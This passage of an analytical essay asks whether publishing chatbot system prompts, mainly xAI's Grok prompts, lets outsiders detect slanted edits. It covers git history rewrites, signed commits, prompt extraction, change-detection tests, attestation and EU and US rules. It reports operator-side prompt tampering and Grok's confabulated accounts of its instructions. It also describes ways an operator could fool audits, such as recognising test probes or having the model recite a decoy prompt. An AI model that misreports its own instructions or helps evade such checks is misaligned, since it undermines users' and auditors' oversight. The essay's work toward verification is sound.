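The comparison is also loose. The Decoder did not report asking the same set of questions many times before and after. Users had chosen to post most of the February answers, presumably because they were striking, and The Decoder acknowledged at the time that Grok sometimes defended Musk and Trump. In May it wrote that the answers had stayed softer after xAI removed the February line, but reporters who asked in the days after the removal got mixed results, including one quite blunt answer about Musk. If there was a real shift, some of it probably came later.

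In April 2025 people had only xAI's word that the prompt was the same. An accurate public prompt would have let them rule out a difference in the prompt, but it wouldn't have helped them choose among the other explanations.

More careful measurements have the same limitation. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared two releases of Grok on the same conversations about abortion, with users of different political identities. In February 2026, Grok 3 took a position in at most 8% of its answers, both to the first test question and to the first message pressing it for one. In July, Grok 4.3 took a position on the first question with 34% of strongly liberal users. The study concludes that outsiders can't observe whether xAI intended the change or it was a side effect of training. Nobody can repeat the Grok 3 test, because that model is no longer available.

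### An edit to the repository's past

A company might want to hide that a bad line was ever in its published prompt. Git, the software that keeps a GitHub repository's history, makes this hard to do without leaving evidence. The Git manual describes Git as, at its core, a simple store where a user can put any content and get back a key for retrieving it. The key is a hash of the content, so in practice different content gets a different key.

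*What does a PGP signature on a git commit prove?* (2020), a guide on a site for Linux kernel developers, lists what goes into the hash that identifies a commit: the state of every file, the hash of the previous commit, the names of the author and committer, the dates and the message. Git was using the SHA-1 hash function, which the guide says experts no longer consider strong enough in general, though the guide's author knew of no effective attack on git's use of it.

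This example uses a prompt with three commits. The identifiers in the table are invented and short, but the real ones in the guide have 40 characters.

| Commit | Prompt in the original history | Names as previous | Identifier | Prompt in the rewritten history | Names as previous | Identifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Be truthful. | none | 7f3 | Be truthful. | none | 7f3 |
| 2 | Be truthful. Keep answers short. Ignore critics of the owner. | 7f3 | c58 | Be truthful. Keep answers short. | 7f3 | 41d |
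| 3 | Be truthful. Keep answers short. Use the user's language. | c58 | 2e9 | Be truthful. Keep answers short. Use the user's language. | 41d | b06 |

In the original history, commit 2 adds an instruction to ignore critics of the owner and commit 3 removes it. Somebody then rewrites commit 2 so that the instruction never appears. Because the content is different, the commit's identifier changes from c58 to 41d. The prompt in commit 3 is the same as before, but the commit also has to name its predecessor, and the change from c58 to 41d is enough to give commit 3 a new identifier. Any later commits would get new identifiers for the same reason. Rapaport, Pautet and colleagues (2025), in *Altered Histories in Version Control System Repositories*, call this a "snowball effect".

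Someone who first visits the repository after the rewrite sees a consistent history with no sign of c58. Proving the rewrite requires a record from before it. The old identifier, 2e9, is enough to show that the history changed, but only a full copy shows what was removed. Even a full copy may not convince a skeptic, because anyone can build a repository with whatever commits they like. A copy held by an independent archive is more persuasive.

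Rapaport and colleagues used such an archive, Software Heritage, which visits public repositories periodically and keeps their earlier states. Of 111 million repositories, about 1.2 million had lost at least one commit between visits. Some owners had changed a software license retroactively, and others had removed passwords or private keys published by mistake.

Another source is GHArchive, an independent log of GitHub activity that records the identifiers involved each time someone uploads commits. Mockus (2026), in *Was It Never Collected, or Rewritten Away?*, looked for breaks in the sequence of identifiers and found signs of replaced history in about a quarter of 78 million repositories. This is far more than Rapaport and colleagues found, probably in part because periodic visits miss changes made between them. Because replaced history is this common, a rewrite alone is weak evidence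 of wrongdoing. The log doesn't contain the files, so it can show that a commit disappeared but not which instruction was in it.

For Grok, this matters most when someone searches the history and finds nothing. In July 2025, Willison searched for one of the lines that xAI had blamed for the antisemitic posts and did not find it. He concluded that xAI had never published the line, which assumes that nobody had removed an old commit. That assumption is very likely true, and an archived copy from early July would let someone check it.

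### What a signed commit proves

In *Signing commits in git explained*, Chacon shows how easily someone could fake his name on an unsigned commit. Two commands set the author's name and email address, and a third records a commit that appears to be his.

The author's software signs a commit with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature shows that someone who controlled the private key signed exactly this content. Because the content includes the hash of the previous commit, the signature also covers the whole history before it. An outsider who had kept a commit signed with xAI's key could answer the skeptic, because faking the commit would require that key.

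GitHub marks commits with valid signatures as "Verified". GitHub's *About commit signature verification* explains that GitHub signs the edits people make on its website, so the badge on those edits depends on GitHub knowing who was logged in. A missing badge is weak evidence of tampering, because one common way of merging a pull request creates new commits that GitHub can't sign for the author.

A signature also doesn't show that a second person approved the edit, so a rogue employee with a valid key can sign a bad line. *Protecting Code Integrity with PGP*, a guide on Linux.com, warns that a properly signed commit can look legitimate and still contain a bug that damages the signer's reputation. Git therefore offers a separate signature on the upload, which certifies that the uploader meant to put the commit there. But even with both signatures, outsiders wouldn't know whether xAI had deployed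 the file.

The date on a commit is only what its author claims, even when the author signs the commit. Willison's *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (2026) uses a git history of Anthropic's prompts that he built with invented dates. The oldest commits in that history look about 21 months older than they are, and if he hadn't disclosed this, a visitor could easily think they were made as the prompts came out.

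GitHub can supply a more reliable date for signed commits. When it verifies the signature on a newly uploaded commit, it stores a timestamp that nobody can edit. The timestamp proves that the commit existed by then, but it doesn't show whether or when the prompt went live.

An outside copy can be useful even if its dates are artificial. Willison (2026) noticed in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* that by September 2026 Anthropic had rearranged the prompts on its website into a separate page for each model. There is no sign that it altered any old prompts. An ordinary web page has no chain of hashes to verify this, but someone could compare the new pages with the copy Willison made in April.

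### Would a repository have revealed the February and May edits?

xAI had no public prompt repository at the time of either edit, so it had no published file to leave undeployed and no public history to rewrite.

Whether a public repository would have revealed the February change depends on which of Babuschkin's accounts is right. If reviewers missed the line about Musk and Trump in a larger update, and xAI had published that update promptly, anyone could have read the line. The gain would have been modest, because users found it within six days anyway by asking Grok for its instructions. If the employee put the line straight into the live service, the public file would not have shown it.

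The repository that xAI opened in response to the May edit probably wouldn't have revealed that edit. According to xAI, somebody circumvented its code review at about 3:15 in the morning. That person is unlikely to have updated a public copy of the prompt, and probably no colleague would have done so at that hour, so outsiders would most likely have seen the approved prompt throughout the incident. The same is true if the instruction came in through a peripheral tool, as some people suspected.

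A public copy of the approved prompt could still have helped people investigate, because they could have compared it with the text that Tufekci got from Grok and seen which lines were supposedly new. A repository that updated automatically from the live settings would have helped much more. If the edit was in those settings, the repository would have recorded its exact wording, which xAI has never released.

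### Does publication deter tampering?

Publishing prompts may discourage some edits that a repository couldn't reveal. An engineer who proposes a slanted line through the normal process has to expect strangers to read it. A manager who wants to slant Grok secretly has to maintain a second prompt, with help from engineers who know that the public one is false. Any of them might talk, and a false public file is harder to excuse than an unpublished one. Babuschkin made a related argument when he defended open prompts in February, and a Hacker News commenter called readable prompts a "public defense mechanism".

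Publishing prompts doesn't deter a company that is willing to defend a controversial instruction in public. xAI published its instruction about politically incorrect claims, removed it after Grok's antisemitic posts, and soon restored a version of it.

The more serious objection is that deterrence works only if someone compares the published prompt with the running one, for example by getting Grok to print its instructions. Otherwise, an employee who can edit the live service could leave the public file unchanged and have little to fear from it. Occasional checks might be enough to deter them, if they couldn't predict the checks and a mismatch would cause a scandal. But xAI seems to have stopped updating the repository in December 2025, so anyone who found a difference now would reasonably assume that the public file was out of date.

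## Can outsiders find out which prompt is actually running?

Outsiders can gather good evidence about the prompt Grok is running, but without evidence from xAI they can't prove what it contains or that it matches the published version. They can ask the chatbot for its instructions, which produced a genuine line in February 2025 and a text of doubtful authenticity in May. They can also test whether its answers have changed.

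### Asking the model

Asking a model for its system prompt often works because the prompt is part of the text the model receives, and language models are very good at repeating that text. But the model generates its answer one likely word at a time, and nothing checks the result against the original. It may shorten a long prompt or leave parts out. If a user asks about an instruction that isn't there, the model may make up a plausible one. Operators can also tell a model to keep its prompt private, or filter the text out of its answers.

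Because xAI publishes its prompts, researchers have been able to check an extracted prompt against the official text. *Just Ask* (2026), a study of prompt extraction, obtained a prompt from Grok 4.1 Fast that scored 0.89 for similarity of meaning, where 1 is a perfect match. The extracted prompt had the right structure and correct details about xAI's paid subscription. This is good enough to get the gist, but less useful for catching tampering, because one slanted sentence in a long prompt would hardly lower the score. The score also can't show whether the remaining difference came from the model's mistakes or from a mismatch between the running and published prompts.

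*Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) made a stricter comparison, between five of Anthropic's published Claude prompts and leaked versions of them. For four of the prompts, between 76% and 94% of the five-word sequences in the official text appeared word for word in the leaked file, but for the fifth the share was 38%. The leaked files were also about 17,000 words longer on average, mostly because they included instructions for using tools. A mismatch between an extracted prompt and the published one is therefore fairly normal, and is weak evidence of tampering by itself.

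Researchers can check an extracted prompt by comparing it with other copies. *AISPA* (2026), a study that audits system prompts on behalf of users, found high overlap between copies of the same product's prompt in independent collections, but could not confirm that the companies were still using those versions. Agreement between copies is evidence that the prompt is real, because a model that invents an instruction will often word it differently the next time. The evidence is weaker if the copies have a common source. Patsakis and colleagues found 29 groups of near-identical files in the four collections they merged, and some of these groups may each come from a single leak that several people saved.

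In May 2025, Grok's accounts of its instructions partly agreed. It told Nolan and Smith that xAI had explicitly directed it to accept the "white genocide" narrative and to treat "Kill the Boer" as racially motivated. The text that Tufekci obtained contains both points. Landymore reports in *Grok AI Claims Elon Musk Told It to Go on Lunatic Rants* that the text also included an instruction to reflect this perspective "even if the query is unrelated". That would explain the replies about baseball and pets. But Grok could have invented that instruction from posts about those replies, and Tufekci noted that the text might be a hallucination.

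Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, thought the wording was invented but that Grok had worked out roughly what happened. He suspected that a separate model with access to X and the web was giving Grok a "Post Analysis" along with each question, and that somebody had slanted that model's instructions. If so, a user could extract Grok's own system prompt perfectly and find nothing wrong with it. But Fraser's theory relied on Grok's mentions of a Post Analysis, so it has some of the same weaknesses as the text he doubted.

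xAI's statement that someone had modified the bot's prompt came later and, in Platformer's view, essentially confirmed the leading theory. It makes the gist of Grok's account more likely, but it doesn't confirm any particular sentence.

Grok also told Nolan and Smith that it had brought up South Africa because the instruction "overrode" its usual process. This explanation deserves even less trust, because a model can copy an instruction from its input, but its input doesn't include a record of what caused its earlier answers. X briefly suspended the Grok account in August 2025, and Grok then gave users conflicting explanations, according to AFP's *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* (2025). Musk called the suspension "just a dumb error" and, as PC Gamer reported, wrote that Grok "doesn't actually know why it was suspended".

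A refusal can be just as hard to interpret. In July 2025, Willison relayed a report from an anonymous Grok 4 Heavy user who had asked for the system prompt. After more than a minute and a half, Grok replied that it was unable to show it. When the user asked whether the prompt contained explicit instructions not to reveal it, Grok answered "Yes." This seemed to reverse Babuschkin's promise in February that xAI would not protect its prompts.

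Willison soon added two corrections. A screenshot from another user suggested that the app had trouble displaying XML tags, the labels in angle brackets that mark off parts of Grok's prompt, so the model might have printed its prompt and the app might have failed to show it. Willison also thought that Grok 4 Heavy might have searched the web and found the prompt for the regular Grok 4, in which case the text in the screenshot wasn't Heavy's own prompt. He concluded that it was impossible to tell. Grok's "Yes" doesn't help much, since the user had suggested the explanation.

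Once a prompt is published on GitHub, a chatbot that can search the web can find it and print it when asked for its instructions. A perfect match between the chatbot's answer and the published prompt may therefore only show that the model looked it up.

Extraction is better at finding a bad instruction than at ruling one out. If a strange instruction appears in the same words in several new conversations with web search off, and isn't in the published prompt, xAI should have to explain it. But the prompt may contain an instruction that extraction doesn't reveal. Even in February, when users extracted the right text, they couldn't be sure of it until Babuschkin confirmed it, as reported by Fortune (2025).

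### Testing for changed answers

Outsiders can also test the model's behavior instead of relying on its descriptions of itself. A tester sends the same questions, or probes, at regular intervals and checks whether the answers have changed.

Suppose an edit changes 2% of the answers to a tester's probes, and the tester can recognize a changed answer. If the probes are independent, the tester's chance of detecting the edit with 150 of them is 1 − 0.98^150, or about 95%. If the edit changes only 0.1% of the answers, that chance falls to 14%, and the tester needs about 3,000 probes to get back to 95%.

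Asking Grok more questions doesn't help if they are about the wrong subject. A thousand questions about cooking would probably not have revealed the February edit about Musk, Trump and misinformation. If that edit changed half of the answers to questions about who spreads misinformation, five such questions would have revealed it with probability 1 − 0.5^5, or about 97%. Testers have to guess the subject in advance, which is easier for Grok than for most chatbots because Musk's interests are well known. But they could still miss an edit by an employee with a less obvious cause.

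Altered answers are also harder to recognize than in the example, because chatbots vary their answers even when the prompt stays the same. If 1% of answers look odd when nothing has changed, 150 probes will produce at least one odd answer 78% of the time. Testers therefore have to compare many answers from before and after a suspected change. Golbeck did something similar by eye in May 2025, when she noticed that Grok's replies were much more alike than chatbot answers usually are.

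*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) turned this comparison into a formal test. The researchers collect answers from a trusted copy of a model and from the service they want to check, then count the positions at which pairs of answers differ. If pairs from different sources differ more than pairs from the same source, they conclude that the service has altered the model. In simulations, the test missed a typical alteration a little less than a quarter of the time. But the researchers tested only changes to the model or its output, such as compressed weights or a hidden watermark, and not edits to a system prompt.

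Researchers later looked for much smaller signs of a change. Before a model produces a word, it assigns a probability to every candidate, and some services share these probabilities with programmers. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the letter "x" to 189 services every hour and recorded the probabilities for the start of the reply. In the laboratory, this method detected a single step of additional training.

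The study's method might even catch a narrow prompt edit when none of the test questions concern its subject. A new sentence in the system prompt changes the model's input for every request, so it may slightly shift the probabilities in unrelated answers. The study cites Grok's three incidents of 2025 as a reason for monitoring and includes prompt edits among the changes the method is meant to detect. But its controlled experiments altered only the models' weights, so it is unclear how well the method would detect one added sentence.

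Many services don't reveal the probabilities a model assigns to words. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes without them. The method sets the model to always choose the most likely word, then looks for inputs where two words are almost exactly tied. Repeating one of these inputs returns sometimes one word and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model usually breaks the tie, after which only one of the words appears.

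A word can also go missing by chance. If two words are equally likely, the probability that *n* answers all contain the same one is 2 × (1/2)^*n*, which is 25% for three answers and 0.2% for ten. In their live trial, the researchers took three answers a day for each input, averaged over up to five inputs, and counted only shifts that lasted at least four days. The four-day minimum was sensible for finding permanent changes, but it would have missed the May edit, which was apparently gone within a day.

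In *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested a way to tell whether a service is using a particular system prompt, to help companies find stolen copies of their prompts. For each of eight tasks, they wrote an original prompt, a reworded copy and an unrelated prompt from the same field, then used software to measure how similar the answers were in meaning. The reworded copy's answers were usually closer to the original's than the unrelated prompt's were. About 25 questions were enough in most cases.

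The table gives results for all four methods. AUC is the chance that a test scores a genuine case, such as a service that has changed, higher than a false one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Study | What the test compares | Size | Accuracy | Cost and live results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | A service with a trusted copy of the model | 25 prompts, about 10 answers each | Detects a median of 77.4% of alterations, with 5% false alarms | Under $1 per audit. Flagged 11 of 31 services |
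| Chauvin and colleagues (2025) | A service with its own past, from probabilities | 290 altered versions of 5 models | AUC 0.915 | About $0.14 a year for hourly checks. 37 suspected changes in over four months |
| Chauvin and colleagues (2026) | A service with its own past, from words alone | Altered versions of 9 models | AUC 0.9 | About $2.20 a year for hourly checks. 8 changes at 53 services in 23 days |
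| Chen and colleagues | A service with a known system prompt | 288,000 answers from 4 model families | AUC 0.876 on the same model, 0.725 across models | No test on a live product |

An outsider could test Grok with the fingerprint method by running xAI's published prompt through the API and comparing the answers with the live chatbot's. If the running prompt was very different, this might show that xAI had never deployed the published one. But the method is meant to treat a reworded prompt as the same prompt, so it would probably report a match if somebody had only added a slanted sentence. It can also fail to recognize a copied prompt. When Chen and colleagues put one sentence asking for a formal tone in front of a copied prompt, the AUC on a task with short answers fell from 0.978 to 0.547, little better than guessing.

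The most sensitive tests are also hard to use on the Grok bot. They were built for APIs, where a tester can control the settings and sometimes see the model's output probabilities. Testers can't do either with the bot on X, and its answers vary with the thread. Monitoring the API instead wouldn't necessarily reveal an edit to the bot's prompt.

One of the 37 suspected changes in the 2025 study was in xAI's grok-4. The method couldn't distinguish between changes to the model, a prompt or the hardware. The researchers had already asked xAI about an earlier suspected change and received no reply. In the 2026 study, a company's public changelog confirmed one of the eight changes, the replacement of a model with an entirely different one.

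Passing a test doesn't prove much either, because the test covers only the questions in the sample. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) makes this point about unofficial resellers of AI models, which it tested with the method of Gao and colleagues. An operator could also recognize the test questions and return the old answers, though it would risk a worse scandal if caught.

These tests would be most useful as an alarm. They are cheap enough for a university or a newspaper to run every hour, and when the results suggested a possible change, people could extract the prompt and look for a new commit on GitHub. If they found no published change, they would have good reason to ask the company what had happened.

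### Evidence from the operator

In a statement explaining Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025, xAI quoted instructions that outsiders had not found in its repository (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). xAI can read the running prompt directly, so the difficulty for outsiders is getting the company to share it promptly and in a form they can trust.

The simplest improvement, which Willison proposed that month, is software that updates the public repository whenever xAI deploys a new prompt. Edits made through the normal deployment system would then appear in public at once, without anyone having to remember to copy them. This would probably take little engineering work. But readers would still have to trust that the software published the prompt the servers were using, and someone who could bypass the deployment system could also avoid publication. The software might also miss text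 that other code adds to the prompt later, as seems to have happened in July 2025.

There is little sign that any major chatbot company publishes its full running prompt in this way. xAI seems to have stopped its manual updates in December 2025. Anthropic's official prompts are at best partial, since they lack most of the tool instructions that Patsakis and colleagues found in the leaked versions.

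An independent auditor with access to xAI's systems could compare the live prompt with the public one, read the code that assembles the live prompt, and see who approved each change. xAI would have to pay for this and let outsiders see confidential systems, and the public would have to trust the auditor. The audits that xAI's risk framework requires are internal.

An auditor also sees only the prompt running at the time of the visit. If the May edit was live for twelve and a half hours, an auditor who checked once a day at a random time would have had about an even chance of catching it. It would be better for the servers to keep a log that employees can't alter, with a hash of every prompt they load. The auditor could then check a whole year in one visit, much as git's chain of hashes lets someone check a repository's history.

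Attestation reduces the need to trust an auditor by using a chip to certify which software is running. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area that even the machine's administrators can't read or change. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that the processor takes a cryptographic measurement of the software in that area and signs a report with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. A user's device can check the signature and compare the measurement with the one for the approved software.

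*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how to build a chatbot service on this principle. The program that runs the model has to be open source so outsiders can examine it, but the weights can stay private because the program only has to check that their hash hasn't changed. It could check a prompt template's hash the same way. If the May editor had changed the live template on such a system, the template's hash would no longer have matched the approved one, and users' devices could have raised an alarm before anyone noticed an odd reply.

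Attestation shows which software is running, but not whether it is any good. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) stresses that a measurement is reassuring only if it can be traced to source code that people have audited and can rebuild themselves. In July 2025, xAI could have attested the faulty update, including the old instructions inside it, and somebody would still have had to read the code and realize what those instructions would do. If the code that added them ran outside the sealed area, the measurement wouldn't have covered them.

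*Trust, but verify* (2025) raises a more basic objection, which is that a company could prove that one model is running in sealed hardware and answer the public with another. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* describes a partial solution, in which the signed report includes the key that secures the user's connection, so the user knows they are connected to the attested program. This could work for the Grok app, but it wouldn't work as it stands for the bot on X, because people read its replies as ordinary posts and have no connection to the program that wrote them. The program would need to sign each reply, together with the hash of its prompt.

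According to *Trust, but verify*, sealed hardware can also cut a processor's speed by up to half, a considerable expense for a company that answers millions of questions. A mathematical alternative, the zero-knowledge proof, would let xAI prove, without revealing the model, that it had run the right calculation. But one such proof takes about 13 minutes even for a small model on expensive hardware, far too slow for a chatbot.

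It is unclear whether any commercial chatbot attests its system prompt today, and xAI did not promise attestation in May 2025. Attestation would also require xAI to keep its public prompts current, because users need an approved version to compare with the running one.

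## Should AI companies have to publish their system prompts?

xAI published Grok's prompts voluntarily and could let them go out of date just as freely. After the May 2025 incident, the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, urged all AI companies to publish their prompts and governments to consider requiring it. The case is good for large consumer chatbots, but a useful rule would have to say much more than "publish the prompt".

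### The argument for a mandate

The AI Futures Project argues that if a prompt is public, nobody can slant it "without everyone knowing". Google had a related problem in 2024, when Gemini drew Black and brown Vikings and Nazi soldiers. The group attributes this to an instruction that told the model to vary gender and ethnicity in pictures of people and not to reveal that it had been told to.

A company willing to take longer could train the slant into the model instead. The group therefore also wants companies to publish their specification, or "spec", which sets out the values they are trying to instill. It doesn't ask them to publish the whole training process, which would be impractical for companies to release and for others to read.

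The group's reasons go well beyond Grok. It expects more people to get their information, and perhaps their opinions, from chatbots, and companies may want to pay to influence the answers. For example, it imagines a sad user who asks ChatGPT for reassurance and is told to ask a psychiatrist about a particular antidepressant. In the longer term, it fears that a few people could use secret instructions to control AI systems far more capable than humans. In some of its war games, the outcome depends on whether the spec tells the AI to obey the chief executive always, or only when orders are legal and go through normal company procedures.

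The February edit to Grok's system prompt is reason enough to want public prompts, even for someone who doesn't accept the argument about control of very powerful systems. That argument depends mainly on the spec.

The AI Futures Project would exempt some text from publication. If a spec listed the most dangerous bomb-making techniques so that the model could avoid them, publishing the list would be foolish. The company could black out that part, explain what kind of material it contained, and say why the public should trust the redaction, for example because outside experts had read the redacted text. This exemption seems sensible, provided that the company can't also use it to hide embarrassing instructions, such as a line about Elon Musk's critics.

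The group thinks a mandate in any large market would make companies disclose their prompts everywhere, which gives governments outside the United States a useful role. This is probably true if a company uses one prompt worldwide. But a company could write a separate prompt for the country with the mandate, and readers elsewhere would then learn little about the prompt used in their own country.

Users seem to favor openness. In the survey for *Who Controls the Conversation?*, 89% of 109 participants wanted some transparency about system prompts, though 73% considered security risks a valid concern. Only 27% wanted the full text, and 23% preferred a summary. The participants were fairly heavy users of AI, so the general public may care less. The full text is still useful to people who read only a summary, because someone else can check the summary against it.

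### What could go wrong

Companies have innocent reasons to keep their system prompts secret. *Who Controls the Conversation?* mentions the risk that users who know a chatbot's safety rules will find ways around them. For instance, an attacker who reads that Grok should assume good intent knows to pretend that a harmful request has a harmless purpose.

Attackers can often extract a secret system prompt, so secrecy mostly keeps it from people who don't try. xAI published Grok 4's safety instructions even though it relied on them heavily. Publication is riskier when a safeguard works only because attackers don't know about it, but a company could handle that with a short redaction. A company that wanted a broader exemption could test whether publication makes its safeguards easier to break by giving the prompt to one group of testers and withholding it from another. If the first group broke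 the safeguards much more often, that would support the exemption.

The trade secret objection has some merit because a prompt can be most of a product. In July 2025, OpenAI launched a study mode for ChatGPT that relied on instructions it had written with teachers. Willison asked the chatbot for them in several ways and got the same text each time. A competitor could have done this too, so publishing the instructions would have done OpenAI little harm. Publication could do more harm to a small business whose main asset is a clever prompt for someone else's model. A mandate could reasonably exempt such businesses and apply only to the companies behind the largest chatbots, where a slanted sentence reaches the most people.

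A published prompt may also give false assurance, since a company could run a different one. One reader of the AI Futures Project post pointed out that the company could use the secret prompt to make the model recite the public one, so the most obvious check, asking the model for its prompt, would fail.

The group replies that companies can also lie about car emissions and calories, but that most are honest about most things because regulators, investors, journalists and customers punish lies more harshly than silence. It wants laws that protect and reward whistleblowers, and expects that a company caught with a secret spec would at least face securities fraud charges.

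That seems too confident about fraud charges, which normally require a false statement that matters to investors. One slanted line about farm attacks might not matter to them. Consumer protection law may fit better, but neither would do much about neglect, which is the more likely problem. A company that leaves old files online without calling them current may not have lied to anyone. A mandate should therefore require companies to state which products each prompt covers and when it was in use, and to publish changes by a deadline. This would make false assurances easier to punish, though outsiders would still need a way to detect them.

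Others object that training shapes a model's opinions more than its prompt does, so a prompt mandate would lead companies to manipulate models through training instead, out of public view. This would happen to some extent, but training is slower than editing a prompt and involves more people, any of whom might object. Making manipulation harder has some value even if it remains possible.

Publishing the spec only partly closes this gap, because a spec describes how a company intends its model to behave and doesn't prove that the company trained it that way. But it does give critics a standard to cite. When OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025, its public spec already had a rule against sycophancy, so critics could base their complaints on that rule and not only on taste.

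### What companies publish now

xAI was not the first frontier developer to publish its prompts. Anthropic began in August 2024, about nine months before xAI. Tech.co's *Secrets of Claude AI to Be Revealed With System Prompt Release Notes* reported its pledge to publish the default prompts for Claude and to log changes as it made them. The oldest prompts in the archive are from July 2024.

The archive lets readers follow changes of policy. *Who Controls the Conversation?* describes how Anthropic first allowed Claude to write creative work with sexual or violent themes, within limits, then prohibited graphic sexual or violent content within months. The archive also shows how Anthropic handles subjects that affect its own interests. In June 2026, it suspended access to two models to comply with US export controls. Willison quotes a later prompt that tells Claude to confirm the suspension if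 asked, to give a fair account instead of its own opinion, and to point users to Anthropic's statement. Because the prompt is public, anyone can read this instruction and criticize it, as some might, for sending users to the company's own version of events.

The archive is far from complete. Anthropic's *System prompts*, the page that introduces it, says that for current models the company publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats, including all those with web search on, use unpublished versions. The archive also lacks most of the tool instructions, and its updates don't apply to the API. It doesn't include the prompt for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which Willison had to intercept.

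Unlike xAI, OpenAI doesn't publish its chatbot's prompts, but it does publish a description of how its models should behave, the Model Spec. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025), the Model Spec runs to about 28,000 words and gives OpenAI's instructions priority over those of the developer who built the product, and the developer's priority over the user's. OpenAI keeps a public history of changes to the document. In October 2025, for example, it added guidance on users with delusions or mania, and told its models to discourage users from becoming emotionally dependent on them.

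The Model Spec is more informative than a prompt about what OpenAI wants from its models in general, but a reader couldn't use it to find a recent addition to ChatGPT's prompt. Business customers have the same difficulty. The developer Tommy Hughes extracted what appeared to be GPT-5's hidden API prompt, which included a setting for fairly brief answers. Willison, who thought the text was probably accurate, wrote that he would be much more comfortable with a hidden prompt if he knew exactly what was in it. OpenAI is more open about its coding agent, Codex, whose instructions include a ban on irrelevant talk of goblins, raccoons and pigeons.

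In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no detailed model specification from Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (Chan, 2026), a policy brief from the research organization GovAI, reports that Google DeepMind had not published its system prompts either. xAI had published prompts, which can serve some of the purposes of a specification. Chan notes that Grok 4's chat prompt prohibited specific actions, such as helping with ransomware, but lacked the examples and exceptions that OpenAI provides.

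Anthropic comes closest to what the AI Futures Project asked for, since it also publishes a constitution describing the values it wants Claude to have. But no major chatbot company seems to publish both a full specification and every prompt its chatbot uses.

### What the rules require

The European Union already has a rule that gives system prompts to regulators rather than the public. The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) covers general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of tasks. CSET, a policy center at Georgetown University, says signatories get a "presumption of conformity," meaning regulators assume that a company following the code complies with the EU's AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which applies to the most powerful models, and CSET lists Grok 3 among them.

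Under Measure 7.1 of that chapter, a company must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model before releasing it. The report must describe the model's intended behavior, including the principles it should follow, the topics it should refuse, and "the system prompt". The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. The company has to publish only a summary, and only if one is needed to assess or reduce large-scale risks. It may remove anything from the summary that is commercially sensitive or would weaken its safeguards, so it could probably leave the prompt out.

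The phrase "the system prompt" is unclear for a product like Grok, which has several. Chan argues that the code requires the prompts for all of a company's own products that use the model. To show why this matters, he notes that Grok 4's chat prompt included an instruction, missing from the API prompt, to take a nonpartisan view when a user demands a partisan answer. He doesn't think the requirement generally extends to other businesses' prompts, which the model's developer can't foresee.

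Chan also thinks that the prompts a company submits must match the ones in use. He suggests that the AI Office ask companies whether their prompts are up to date, compare them cautiously with extracted copies, and request documents on how the companies prevent unauthorized changes. If the office requested such documents from xAI, it might learn what the "additional checks" of May 2025 were, though the public still might not.

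The code's timetable doesn't suit prompt edits. A company normally has to update the report on its most capable models every six months. It must update sooner if something materially undermines its case that the model's risks are acceptable, and before release if the cause is a deliberate change to the model. Removing the refusal rules might undermine that case enough to require an early update, but adding a slanted line about the news media probably wouldn't. Short-lived edits like those of May and July 2025 could easily be made and reversed between two reports.

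The US government has a weaker rule for its own purchases. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a White House memorandum, lists the minimum information that federal agencies should request from sellers of language models. The list doesn't include system prompts, but an agency may ask for them if it needs more evidence that a model is truthful and politically neutral. The seller then gives them to the agency and does not have to publish them. The memorandum advises against demanding "sensitive technical data, such as specific model weights", which suggests that the government considers prompts less sensitive.

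The memorandum might encourage publication because it bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or they are "readily accessible to the end user". A company could argue that a slanted instruction meets the second condition if the system prompt is public, but not if it is secret.

### Would the 2025 edits count as incidents?

If a company had to report a bad prompt edit, regulators could demand the facts that xAI left out in May 2025. But lawmakers wrote the reporting rules for much more serious events.

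The European Commission's (2025) draft guidelines from September 2025 say that the AI Act requires companies to report only "serious incidents", and that it doesn't define "incident" by itself. The definition of a serious incident, quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. An AI system can cause the harm indirectly. The law firm Latham & Watkins gives the example of a wrong medical analysis that does harm only after a doctor acts on it.

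The February edit wouldn't qualify, because as far as anyone knows it caused none of these harms. The May edit probably wouldn't either. The antisemitic posts of July are a closer case, since they attacked people for their religion and ethnicity, but a regulator would have to identify which EU obligation xAI had breached. Timing would have been an obstacle for all three. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, and the Commission could enforce them only a year later.

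A report under the code would have been valuable. For a breach of fundamental rights, a signatory has 15 days to give the start and end dates, the chain of events and its response. A final report, due within 60 days of resolving the incident, must analyze the root cause, including any "failures or circumventions" of the company's safeguards. A final report on the May edit could have covered how somebody got around the code review, if xAI counted the review as a safeguard.

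California's SB 53, which xAI's risk framework cites, took effect in January 2026. It doesn't require companies to publish their prompts, and it sets a higher threshold for reporting incidents. Companies must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office. These include death or injury caused by tampering with a model's weights or by losing control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its own developer. The 2025 edits changed Grok's prompts, not its weights, and nobody is known to have been hurt. Even an edit that deleted Grok's refusal rules would probably count only if a catastrophe followed.

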